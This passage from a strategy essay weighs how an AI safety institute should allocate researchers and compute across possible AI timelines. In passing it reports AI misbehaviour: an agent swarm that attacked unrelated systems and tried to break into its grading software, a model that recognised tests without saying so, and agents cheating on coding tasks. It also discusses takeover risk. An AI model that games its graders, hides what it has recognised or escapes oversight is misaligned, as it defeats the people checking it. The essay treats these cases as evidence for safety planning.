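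These ratios are fragile. The fall after 2035 depends heavily on the view that Chinese dominance would be much more dangerous than American dominance. If the first estimator had given both countries the same 7 percent risk in 2045, the top row would be 94 percent instead of 75. Forethought acknowledges this and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put the short timeline first. The method of multiplying the factors together is still valid. At equal odds, someone who thinks the 2035 future is worth 1.4 times as much as the 2027 one should favour the short timeline only if their work would reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.4 times as much on that timeline.

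Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet that threshold, because on a short timeline the field lacks skilled people more than money. It thinks funders probably don't, since nobody can train thousands of researchers or start dozens of organisations in a year. It suggests that funders aim closer to 2035, when they may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. The prospect of paying for AI researchers is a weaker reason to wait than it was when Forethought wrote in January, because agents already do useful alignment research for a few dollars an hour on problems where results can be scored. The researchers' advantage has also shrunk, because in January they had almost two years until the end of 2027, and now a one-year project like the monitor would only just finish in time.

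Forethought makes the opposite recommendation for work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup. It tentatively suggests planning for 2045, because that work is only useful if AI doesn't take over, and a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. Both of the institute's projects are mainly about preventing a takeover.

### Ord's case for slower projects

In 2014, Ord advised leaving most specific research for later, but he now worries that people who work on AI risk have gone too far towards quick projects. He wants them to hedge against AI arriving early, which means giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments still hedge too little, while specialists already hedge a lot and may now be betting that AI will come soon. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole range of work.

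Ord uses the example of a book that takes about five years to go from plan to influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. If the author's best quick alternative is worth less than 80 percent of what the book would be worth if it arrived in time, the book is the better choice.

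More generally, if *q* is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project has to be worth 1/(1 − *q*) times as much as the quick alternative. That factor is 1.25 at Ord's 20 percent, 2 at 50 percent and 5 at 80 percent. Ord doesn't think such factors are rare, since founding an organisation or a research field can do many times more good than the next best use of the same years. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said this would hardly matter if the project started with ten or a hundred times the impact.

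This is a strong argument against rejecting all slow projects, though it doesn't support any particular one. A theory of goals that engineers could use might be worth a hundred monitors, but nobody has built one, and the calculation should also include the chance that the theorists fail for ordinary scientific reasons. Ord also concedes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which adds to the value of quick projects and sometimes outweighs the other effects. He guesses that when a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for timelines.

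A long timeline also changes which projects make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the American government may all be different. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. He therefore discounts work that depends on the details of today's AI when planning for long timelines. The institute's monitor clearly depends on them, because it is useful only while AI systems write out their reasoning in a form that people or other models can read.

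Ord warns that people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made five years of work pointless. But feeling foolish afterwards isn't evidence that the decision was bad, and the least embarrassing plan may not be the one that does the most good.

### Wentworth's eighteen months

John Wentworth, whose work on natural latents belongs to agent foundations, once argued that alignment researchers could mostly ignore timelines. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he estimated that a competent team would need at most 18 months to build, test and deploy the best available alignment idea. He argued that if powerful AI was further off than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they had ten years or a hundred. For training new people, he put the relevant period at about five years.

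Several readers disagreed. Daniel Paleka replied that short timelines make the first dangerous systems more likely to resemble current ones. Tools for looking inside today's models might fail completely on a different design, so a researcher who builds such tools has to care whether AI is five years away or twenty-five. Wentworth agreed that the design matters, but thought researchers should ask about it directly instead of inferring it from a date. Another reader, jacob_cannell, argued that theory comes early in the history of any technology, so if AI was less than ten years away, the time for new theory had already passed. Others had worked out the basic aerodynamics, for example, decades before the Wright brothers were building aeroplanes.

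A third objection was that some work, such as defining agency, becomes useful only after years of effort. Wentworth doubted this because he expects good foundational work to solve problems that many approaches share, which would make it useful along the way. If he is right, timelines matter less to the institute's theorists than they appeared to in the calculations so far.

By Wentworth's own test, though, timelines matter now. He accepted that they become relevant once there is a real chance of powerful AI within about 18 months, which few forecasters saw in 2022. The 18 months from December 2026 to June 2028 include OpenAI's target date and the year that Lifland and colleagues consider most likely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows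 down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year.

Wentworth also acknowledged that the 18 months would shrink if building things became faster, and AI has made engineering much faster. A team that needs only four months to deploy its best idea can spend longer looking for a better one, but it is hard to know when the last four months have begun. One commenter observed that nobody who predicted a five-year timeline is likely to conclude, three and a half years later, that they must start building that day.

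### A rule for dividing the staff

The director can combine probabilities and values in a simple calculation. Suppose the institute has 30 researchers and plans for Forethought's three dates. For each date, let *p* be its probability, *v* the value of the future if people avoid a takeover, and *x* the number of staff whose work is meant for it. Suppose too that returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, so that every doubling of effort reduces the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit is then proportional to the sum, over the three dates, of

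*p* × *v* × ln(*x*)

One more person working towards a given date adds about *p* × *v* / *x*. If that figure were higher for one date than for another, the director could improve the split by moving someone to the date with the higher figure. At the best split, the figure is therefore equal for all three dates, so *x* is proportional to *p* × *v*.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for 2027, 0.4 for 2035 and 0.3 for 2045, and the values are 1, 1.4 and 0.8. The probabilities are invented. The values are relative to the 2027 future, and 1.4 and 0.8 are round numbers between Forethought's two estimates. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 0.30, 0.56 and 0.24, which add up to 1.10, so the shares are 27, 51 and 22 percent. Of the 30 researchers, about 8 would prepare for 2027, 15 for 2035 and 7 for 2045.

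This version assumes that the same effort reduces the risk equally on every timeline. If people can achieve more on short timelines, as Forethought thinks experienced researchers can, the director should multiply each product by a third number for achievable risk reduction. With illustrative values of 2, 1 and 0.5, the products become 0.60, 0.56 and 0.12, and the shares become 47, 44 and 9 percent, or about 14, 13 and 3 people.

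The result depends even more on the probabilities. The next table repeats both calculations for a director who mostly trusts the early forecasts and for one who mostly trusts the late ones.

| Probability of 2027, 2035, 2045 | Staff if risk reduction is equal | Staff if it is weighted 2, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 16, 12, 2 | 22, 7, 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 8, 15, 7 | 14, 13, 3 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3, 13, 14 | 7, 15, 8 |

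The number of people assigned to 2027 ranges from 3 to 22 across the rows, so no row should be treated as a precise answer. But every row splits people between dates, because under logarithmic returns the first few people on any problem add a great deal. If returns were constant, the rule would put all 30 on whichever date had the largest product.

The rule also treats each person's work as useful for only one date. Good definitions might help on all three dates, and a monitor built for 2027 might still be useful in 2035 if AI systems haven't changed much. The split matters less when more of the work is useful for several dates.

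Its most serious omission is that staff can move between problems. Suppose the 7 people assigned to 2045 spent the next 13 months on the 2027 problem instead. That would almost double the effort on 2027, from 8 people to 15, and reduce the researcher-years for the 2045 work by less than 6 percent. On these numbers, the temporary transfer is clearly worthwhile, and transferring the 15 people assigned to 2035 looks good too. A director who followed this reasoning would put everybody on the nearest deadline.

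The rule has limits. There may not be enough useful projects that a team can finish in a year to occupy thirty people. Some work, such as the definitions, can't safely wait another year. And if 2027 passes quietly, 2028 will become the nearest deadline, and the same argument for postponing everything else will apply again. The rule is therefore more useful for commitments that are hard to reverse, such as hiring theorists or promising a five-year grant, than for deciding what people who can easily switch should do this year.

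### Why one institute can specialise

The calculation so far leaves out everyone outside the institute. Returns diminish with the total effort on a problem, whoever supplies it, so *x* should count the whole field. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 other researchers work on AI safety, with 700 preparing for 2027, 200 for 2035 and 100 for 2045. One more person then adds about 0.0004 (0.30/700) for 2027, 0.0028 (0.56/200) for 2035 and 0.0024 (0.24/100) for 2045.

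The first of the institute's researchers does more than six times as much good by preparing for 2035 as for 2027. Preparing for 2035 is still the better choice for the thirtieth, because the figure for 2035 has only fallen to about 0.0024 by then. So all 30 should work for 2035, even though the best split for the field as a whole is still 27, 51 and 22 percent. Doubling the weight on 2027 and halving the weight on 2045 doesn't change that choice. If the field's other researchers were instead divided 300, 500 and 200, the three figures would be within 20 percent of each other, and the director could assign staff according to their skills.

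Ord reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He told Wiblin that somebody should work on each plausible timeline, but individuals don't have to hedge against all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Splitting a small team has drawbacks, since three theorists may make little progress where ten would succeed, and few people are equally good at building monitors and choosing definitions.

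Specialising works only if different organisations choose different dates. When a striking forecast appears, as in November, every director reads it in the same week, and each may sensibly decide to shift work towards 2027. If they all do, work for that date becomes crowded while slower projects lose their staff. If forecasts then move later again, as they did in 2025, the slower projects will have lost a year and perhaps the people who understood them. Large funders are better placed to prevent this than any institute, because they see many applications and can ask what the others are doing.

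A specialised institute still needs a plan in case its timeline is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it relies on 2027 and has no fallback. A director who puts nearly everyone on the theory could prepare for 2027 by keeping a few engineers on a basic monitor, which the theorists need anyway. One who puts nearly everyone on the monitor could provide a fallback by having the team check whether it still works with each new generation of models, and by deciding in advance what they will build if it doesn't.

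## Dividing AI labour between capability and safety research

How long the institute has depends mainly on what the leading laboratories do with their AI agents. A laboratory that wants to move its human research into another field has to retrain its researchers or hire new ones, but agents can switch from improving a training method to testing a monitor as soon as they get new instructions and enough computing power. A laboratory can therefore shift the balance between capability and safety research in either direction much faster with agents than with people.

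### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that compete for AI labour. In the capability loop, the labour goes into building more capable AI, while in the safety loop it goes into stronger defences that let people use more capable AI safely. Carlsmith thinks alignment research is the most important use of this labour, but AI could also secure the world's software against rogue systems or help governments check that others are keeping an agreement.

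The safety loop can outpace the capability loop, so that people know how to handle each new system before anyone builds it. It can also restrain the capability loop by giving people better evidence of danger and better ways to enforce limits. But while restraint keeps capability from advancing, safety researchers don't get better AI to work with.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a small version of the capability loop. One agent repeatedly rewrote the software that directs a second agent's research. After each rewrite, the second agent attempted a set of machine-learning and programming tasks, and the new version was kept only if it scored higher on held-out data. The underlying language models stayed the same. Over eight days, the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven were kept. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778,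 passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

Such a loop accelerates only if the improved agents are also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues had one of them do the rewriting. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it did the job better than the engineers' agent. In the closest thing to a safety loop so far, Claude Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of a slightly more capable model, but that loop also ran only once.

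### How much faster safety has to go

Suppose dangerous capability is five years away at today's pace, and the safety work that people need by then would take eight. Let *c* again be the speed-up of capability research, and let *s* now be the speed-up of all the necessary safety work, not just the theory. Safety researchers have 5/*c* years, in which they do 5 × *s*/*c* years' worth of work at today's pace, so they fall short by

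8 − 5 × *s*/*c* years' worth of work

| Capability speed-up (*c*) | Safety speed-up (*s*) | Years left | Safety work done, in today's years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

As with the institute's theory, speeding up both kinds of research equally leaves the shortfall unchanged. If capability research goes ten times faster and safety research three times, the shortfall more than doubles. Safety research finishes in time only if its speed-up is at least 8/5, or 1.6, times that of capability research. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up for capability research held across the field, safety research would have to go about three times as fast as without AI.

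An equal speed-up is also worse than the table suggests, because it cuts the calendar time from five years to one. Better agents in laboratories don't make legislatures pass laws five times faster.

### Where safety costs most

The required ratio need not stay at 1.6 as AI becomes more capable. The "safety tax" is the extra investment that developers must make to keep a technology safe. Progress in most technologies doesn't affect anyone's ability to make this investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't help engineers do research. But AI can do both capability and safety research, so the tax rises if AI automates capability research first and falls if it automates safety research first. AI might also help companies and governments agree to make the investment.

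The tax may be fairly low while AI is about as capable as people, because a system at that level would struggle to build its own power base and laboratories could watch for attempts. The tax may fall again for AI far beyond human ability, if earlier systems have by then worked out how to build minds that need little oversight. It would then be highest for mildly to moderately superhuman AI. That is also when one field is most likely to advance much faster than the other, since AI might be superhuman at research with clear measures of success but still lack the philosophical judgement to tell which directions are safe.

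This picture is speculative, and the events of 2026 cast doubt on its low starting point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

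Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve people's defences but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow AI development for only a limited time, he thinks this is a good point to do it, because they can use AI for safety work during the time they gain. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous agents. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

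Carlsmith acknowledges that the sweet spot might not exist, since AI could become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, and that it might be too narrow. If crossing it would take two years at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to less than two and a half months. He also acknowledges that people might be unable to get the AI systems in the sweet spot to do their best work on safety. He doubts that slowing down early uses up a limited supply of restraint, since earlier slowdowns might make later ones easier by giving people practice. He also thinks people should be sceptical of anyone who promises to race ahead to the edge of danger and then slow down.

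He calls the zone beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could overpower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. Safety research could continue there only if people had already made enough progress on shaping what AI systems want.

Some researchers think AI will be either unhelpful or unsafe for alignment work until people have made radical progress without it. The August experiment on ten alignment failures is good evidence that AI can help. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is safe to use for this work, because the agents worked on small models and a monitor checked their code.

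### Why automation may favour capability research

Without intervention, the ratio of *s* to *c* may well be below 1 because capability results are generally easier to judge, as Wehner's scores reflect. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. The best models solved about 20 percent of it when it came out in 2024, and several had passed 85 percent by early 2026. Researchers have few comparable tests for whether a system seeks power or will accept correction.

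Lermen also argues that a model can fake good behaviour but not high ability. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in about 1 percent of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested it had recognised the test in 29 percent. Suppressing that recognition made it behave slightly worse. A good result on a safety test may therefore reveal less about a model than a good result on a coding test.

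Agents cheat on capability tests too, so the contrast with safety research is only partial. Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on programming tasks that had played no part in selecting their agents. The rate was 55 percent for the original agent and 32 percent for the final one, although nobody had selected for honesty. So capability scores can mislead, and better capability research sometimes reduces bad behaviour as a side effect. Being fooled is still worse in safety research, because it may lead a researcher to approve a dangerous model, whereas in capability research it mostly wastes time.

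Scarce computing power could hold back capability research. Davidson doubts that shortages will cancel out most of the gains, but Epoch AI argues that progress from software alone will stall if AI labour can't substitute for computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. If Epoch AI is right, *c* will level off while theoretical safety work, which usually needs few experiments, continues to speed up. That would help the institute's theorists more than it would help safety experiments that compete for the same chips.

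### Moving computing power to safety

A laboratory can raise the ratio of safety to capability research by reserving a share of its computing power for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that initially devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. In the model, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives, so halving its share reduces the pace to 71 percent of its original level.

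Suppose, for illustration, that safety research responds to computing power in the same way as capability research. If the laboratory moves five percentage points of its computing power from capability to safety, capability research slows by about 5 percent and safety research speeds up by 41 percent. Starting from equal speed-ups, the ratio of *s* to *c* rises from 1 to 1.49, and moving a little over six points would bring it to 1.6. The effect is large because the five-point transfer doubles safety's share but takes only a tenth of capability's. If safety research were held up mostly by the time people take to check results or choose definitions, doubling its computing power might speed it up by only 10 percent, and the same transfer would raise the ratio only to 1.16.

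The computing power for safety research could also come from customers. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research by how much service customers lose. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays better models and prolongs the time people live with dangerous ones. In the model's main case, customers lose less service if the computing power comes from them, provided they can use all the computing power that becomes free once capability research is finished. If they can't, they lose less from delay, and capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if research initially uses more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's computing power. One leading laboratory's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73 percent of its computing spending to uses other than serving paying customers,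 so customers would lose less service if the computing power came from capability research.

In the model, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures rest on assumptions about risk rather than data. The advice on timing seems more reliable. Safety research should get more of its computing power early, relative to customers, because early knowledge reduces every later danger.

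### Slowing capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing progress by limiting the computing power used for capability research. In its example, capability research's share of computing power falls from 66 to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research would then run at 55 percent of its previous pace. The five years would become about nine, long enough to finish the eight years of safety work even if safety researchers got none of the freed computing power.

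That works if AI speeds up both fields equally. If it speeds up capability research tenfold and safety research threefold, the same cut would still leave safety more than five years' worth of work short. To close the gap this way alone, the laboratory would have to cut capability research to about 2 percent of its computing power. The effect of any fixed share also shrinks as the laboratory grows. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halves capability research's share will be back to using as much computing power for it within six months.

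### Better AI for safety researchers

Safety teams could also get new models before capability teams do. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month head start would give them agents that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. But they would be relying on a model that hardly anyone had examined. Early access is therefore best suited to work whose results people can check, on machines isolated from the laboratory's other systems.

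The institute can build AI tools for safety research without anyone's permission, even though it can't decide how a laboratory uses its computing power. It could collect examples of agents hiding their intentions, develop scoring methods that are hard to cheat, or write software that helps a general-purpose agent run alignment experiments. Companies will build some of these tools anyway, so the institute might make them available only a few months sooner. But when capability research is ten times faster, one month brings as much progress as ten months do today, so even a small lead could determine whether a defence is ready before the danger it is meant to address.

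Such tools also make extra computing power more useful. A laboratory that doubled the share of computing power it gives to safety would need experiments worth running. The agents used by Wen, Chen and their colleagues did well because people had given them problems whose solutions could be scored.

### What laboratories disclose and promise

Little public data exists on how laboratories divide their computing power. In its September report on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research used about 12 percent. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic classified the work itself.

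Even a small share of a large laboratory's computing power is a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. If half of that went to research, as it did at OpenAI that year, 6 percent of that half would be about 36,000 chips, far more than a small institute could obtain. But the ratio of *s* to *c* depends on how that number compares with the chips used for the laboratory's capability research, which gets most of the rest.

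Other companies have disclosed less. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share by having an AI model classify the titles of published research. This method misses research that companies keep secret, which probably includes much of their capability work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in a year, with computing resources among the main gaps in disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July assessment of nine companies. Four of them did not answer the survey, and protection against existential risks was the weakest category.

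Proposed minimum shares are much higher than 6 percent. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. ptd (2026) suggests in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that a commitment take effect once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

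Companies may find it easier to accept a burden that is deferred, but this trigger is late. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and five points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship and METR's latest doubling time both held, models would reach the trigger score of 205 a little over two years after Astra. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI would have become able to replace human AI researchers perhaps a year before then. ptd admits that the proposal is inadequate but thinks it could set a useful precedent.

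Laboratories have recently made more promises about the pace of development than about how they divide AI labour between capability and safety research. In June, Anthropic said it would pause development only if its rivals verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down. At the end of November, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

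Stopping releases doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Calling for a slowdown doesn't necessarily slow research either. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei called for one while METR was gathering the evidence that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

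Any promise about the pace of AI development needs a measure of progress. Pachocki has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

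Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would log what they use each chip for, and auditors would check the totals before publication. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, auditors could easily confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but they might miss a change as large as Anthropic's entire safety share. Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as safety research.

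### When safety research speeds up capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of why it is hard to divide AI labour between capability and safety research. According to *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, researchers proposed it in 2017 as an alignment method, and five years later it was crucial to making language models useful. The essay predicts that this will happen again, because companies need a reliable way to judge what agents produce before they can automate research, and alignment researchers are working on that problem.

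The essay suggests that failing to align the first automated researchers might be good news, because they would probably be too weak to deceive people for long. Companies would then find them useless, and everyone would have more time. This is less reassuring after the past summer, when OpenAI's agents did useful research and also compromised the company's systems.

A better answer is to choose safety work that helps capability less. The essay favours alignment benchmarks that future AI researchers could optimize, as researchers now optimize capability scores. These benchmarks would have to withstand deliberate cheating by very capable systems, so people would need trustworthy AI to help keep them up to date. Researchers can also learn from some alignment methods that are too inefficient for commercial use.

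A project's effect on capability research matters only relative to its effect on safety research. A project that speeds up safety research by 20 percent and capability research by 5 percent raises the ratio of *s* to *c* by about 14 percent and is worth doing. If the two figures were reversed, the project would lower the ratio by about 12 percent. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share of AI labour before anyone knows how safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capability.

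### Relying on AI help as an excuse to race

Companies that expect AI to solve alignment later may feel free to build more capable AI now. Carlsmith acknowledges that his plan to use AI for alignment research could be used to justify this. It could also make people complacent about the remaining work or distract them from slowing down. But he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before making a very serious attempt to use it, particularly since a long global pause would be so hard to achieve. He considers restraint extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, because difficult problems will still take time.

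Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks people can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

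Much of this dispute depends on how much safety work remains and how far AI can speed it up. Eight years of work would take two if AI made it four times faster, while thirty years of work would take ten if AI made it three times faster. Experiments with agents have begun to provide evidence about the speed-up, at least for problems where results can be scored, but nobody has a good estimate of how much work remains.

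## Preparing long-horizon agendas for AI to continue

Once a laboratory has set agents aside for safety research, someone has to tell them what to work on. For a failure such as sycophancy, a short briefing and a few benchmarks are enough. The institute's theory of goals is harder to hand over, because its theorists still disagree about what the question is. The theorists might also doubt that preparing it is worth the effort, since if AI is going to overtake them in two years, it could start from nothing and still finish long before they would.

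### Nesov's argument

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that they should keep going. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will probably begin to do alignment research before people have finished theories such as agent foundations.
2. At first people will direct those systems, and they can only direct them towards lines of research that somebody has described clearly enough to pass on.
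3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can steer AI along it and judge whether it deserves the effort.
4. Partial progress on a theory is therefore useful even if people alone would have needed decades to finish it.

Without that partial progress, people would have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov was mainly thinking of agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), since work on interpretability or control may be useful soon anyway. The argument holds even if long timelines are unlikely, so someone who is sure that AI is close can accept it.

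The theorists' work helps AI mainly by giving it direction, and the labour it saves is a small part of the benefit. If AI does theory twenty times faster than people, two years of human work saves it about five weeks. The other 18 years of the institute's programme would take it almost eleven months. If the agents had one year, they could lose only about five weeks to a bad definition, such as the one that gives a parked car a goal, and still finish.

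Preparing a long-horizon agenda for AI to continue works only if AI becomes good at theory while people can still direct it, and if it pursues their question honestly. Whoever controls the AI must also be willing to spend its time on the theory. The partial work must point in a useful direction, and enough time must remain to finish the theory and apply it.

A commenter called Haiku disputed the assumption of honesty, writing that the AI people hope to use will be misaligned and that the argument mostly reassures researchers about what they were already doing. But misaligned assistants would be a problem for every plan to automate alignment research, so this is no special reason to drop theory. David Manheim defended the timing, arguing that AI with roughly human abilities could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and that aligning the first might not solve the problems of the second.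 In that case, people could have years to direct AI theorists.

### Who will direct the agents

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that a laboratory's agents will work on an agenda only if the laboratory's leaders, or AI systems they defer to, choose it. Jurkovic concluded that theorists should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. There may also be a period when agents are good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and companies hire experts to supervise large numbers of them. Theorists who lack recognisable credentials or are on bad terms with the companies would be less likely to get these jobs.

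John Wentworth thought this gave laboratory leaders far too much importance. No laboratory was far ahead of the others or kept its best models private for long. As long as one of them kept selling access, outside researchers could use models nearly as good as the best for whatever they liked. He advised learning how to use AI researchers productively.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the laboratories' real advantage is computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they will keep more of it for themselves and outside efforts won't be able to compete. Finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI still arrives first. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling, since building models and using them are different businesses, and also doubted that a lack of computing power would hold alignment research back.

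Thane Ruthenis could imagine all AI companies ceasing to sell their best models to the public. A model might become so useful for hacking that selling it would bring lawsuits and political pressure, or so good at business that its owner would earn more by using it in-house. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. A rival that is 90 days behind has a similar model today, but if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could become a gap like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Ruthenis hoped that some company sympathetic to alignment would arrange early access and share it with trusted researchers.

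Since that exchange in April 2025, Wentworth has turned out to be right about small problems. An internal version of Astra solved ten open problems for less than $2,000 each, a price the institute could afford. OpenAI then offered GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers and outside programmers within days of giving it to a first group of organisations. A theorist told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

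The largest efforts look more like what Teixeira and Ruthenis predicted. According to Turing Post, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, on a model more advanced than Astra, for its Navier–Stokes result on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. At the $4 to $22 an hour that agents cost in the two Anthropic experiments, those 880,000 agent-hours would cost about $3.5 million to $19 million. No outsider could have bought the same run, because OpenAI hadn't released the model. Anthropic's decision in November to stop general releases of new advanced models also widens the gap between AI companies and outsiders.

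Resolution chose to be a large organisation because it expects that some of the best models will stay out of general use for long periods, and that a laboratory may share them only with groups that have invested heavily in security. Sometimes others may also have a say in who gets access. A small institute can follow Wentworth's advice for most of its work, but would be unwise to ignore Jurkovic's. If a problem turns out to need a million agent-hours, the institute will need someone inside a laboratory who wants it solved.

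### What an unfinished theory is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that handing a future AI researcher half a paper on decision theory is probably better than handing it nothing, but questioned how much better. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research ten times less useful, and pointed out that deep theory takes time away from monitoring, interpretability or policy. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing their own work.

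Ord's rule for slow projects makes it possible to see how much this guess matters. It treated a project as worthless if AI arrived first. Suppose the project instead keeps a fraction *r* of its value, because AI can continue it. If *q* is the chance that AI arrives first, the slow project has to be worth

1 / (1 − *q* + *q* × *r*)

times as much as the best quick alternative.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Project then worth nothing | Worth a tenth | Worth half |
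|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Nesov's argument hardly changes the decision for someone who thinks the odds are even, especially if Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is right. But if someone is 95 percent sure that AI will come first, even a tenth of the value cuts the required multiple from 20 to about 7. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect AI soonest. They should also care about raising *r*, which probably depends a great deal on how the theorists leave their work. A clear account of why five definitions failed could save an AI system from trying them again, but a half-finished proof may be worth next to nothing if the system can redo it overnight.

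*r* could even be negative. Charbel-Raphaël worried that if today's agent foundations is on the wrong track, passing it on would entrench bad ideas, and suggested giving future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about method or verification. This worry is fair for theory in particular, because an agent has no score it could use to detect that its instructions were wrong.

### What the experiments with agents tested

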